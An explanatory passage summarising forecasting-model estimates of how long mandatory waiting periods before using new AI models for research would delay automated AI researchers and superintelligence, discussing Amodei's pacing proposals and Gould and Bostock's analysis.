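In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

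The waiting periods that Amodei proposed have more effect because they apply to each new model. The table gives the median delays from the same forecasting model, assuming that a wait applies throughout the takeoff and to every improvement:

| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to the automated researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
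| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait therefore delays the start of the takeoff and also lengthens it. The longer waits add roughly one and a half to three months to the time between the two milestones. That extra time is useful for safety tests, but it wouldn't extend a takeoff from several months to several years.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's latest takeoff model to calculate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. These delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one. For the same reason, the 37-day delay is shorter than the 84 days Häggström got by adding up the waits for six generations.

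If AI's research ability doubles every six months, a model from 60 days ago is about 80% as able as the newest, but if it doubles every month, the older model is only a quarter as able. A fixed wait therefore slows research more when progress is faster, which is the effect Amodei wants.

But Amodei also hopes that pacing could delay critical capabilities by a year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. Even if the delay grew in proportion to the wait, delaying superintelligence by a year would require a wait of nearly six months for every new model. These estimates all come from versions of one group's model, which had not predicted the speed-up that METR found, so the actual delays could be considerably longer or shorter.
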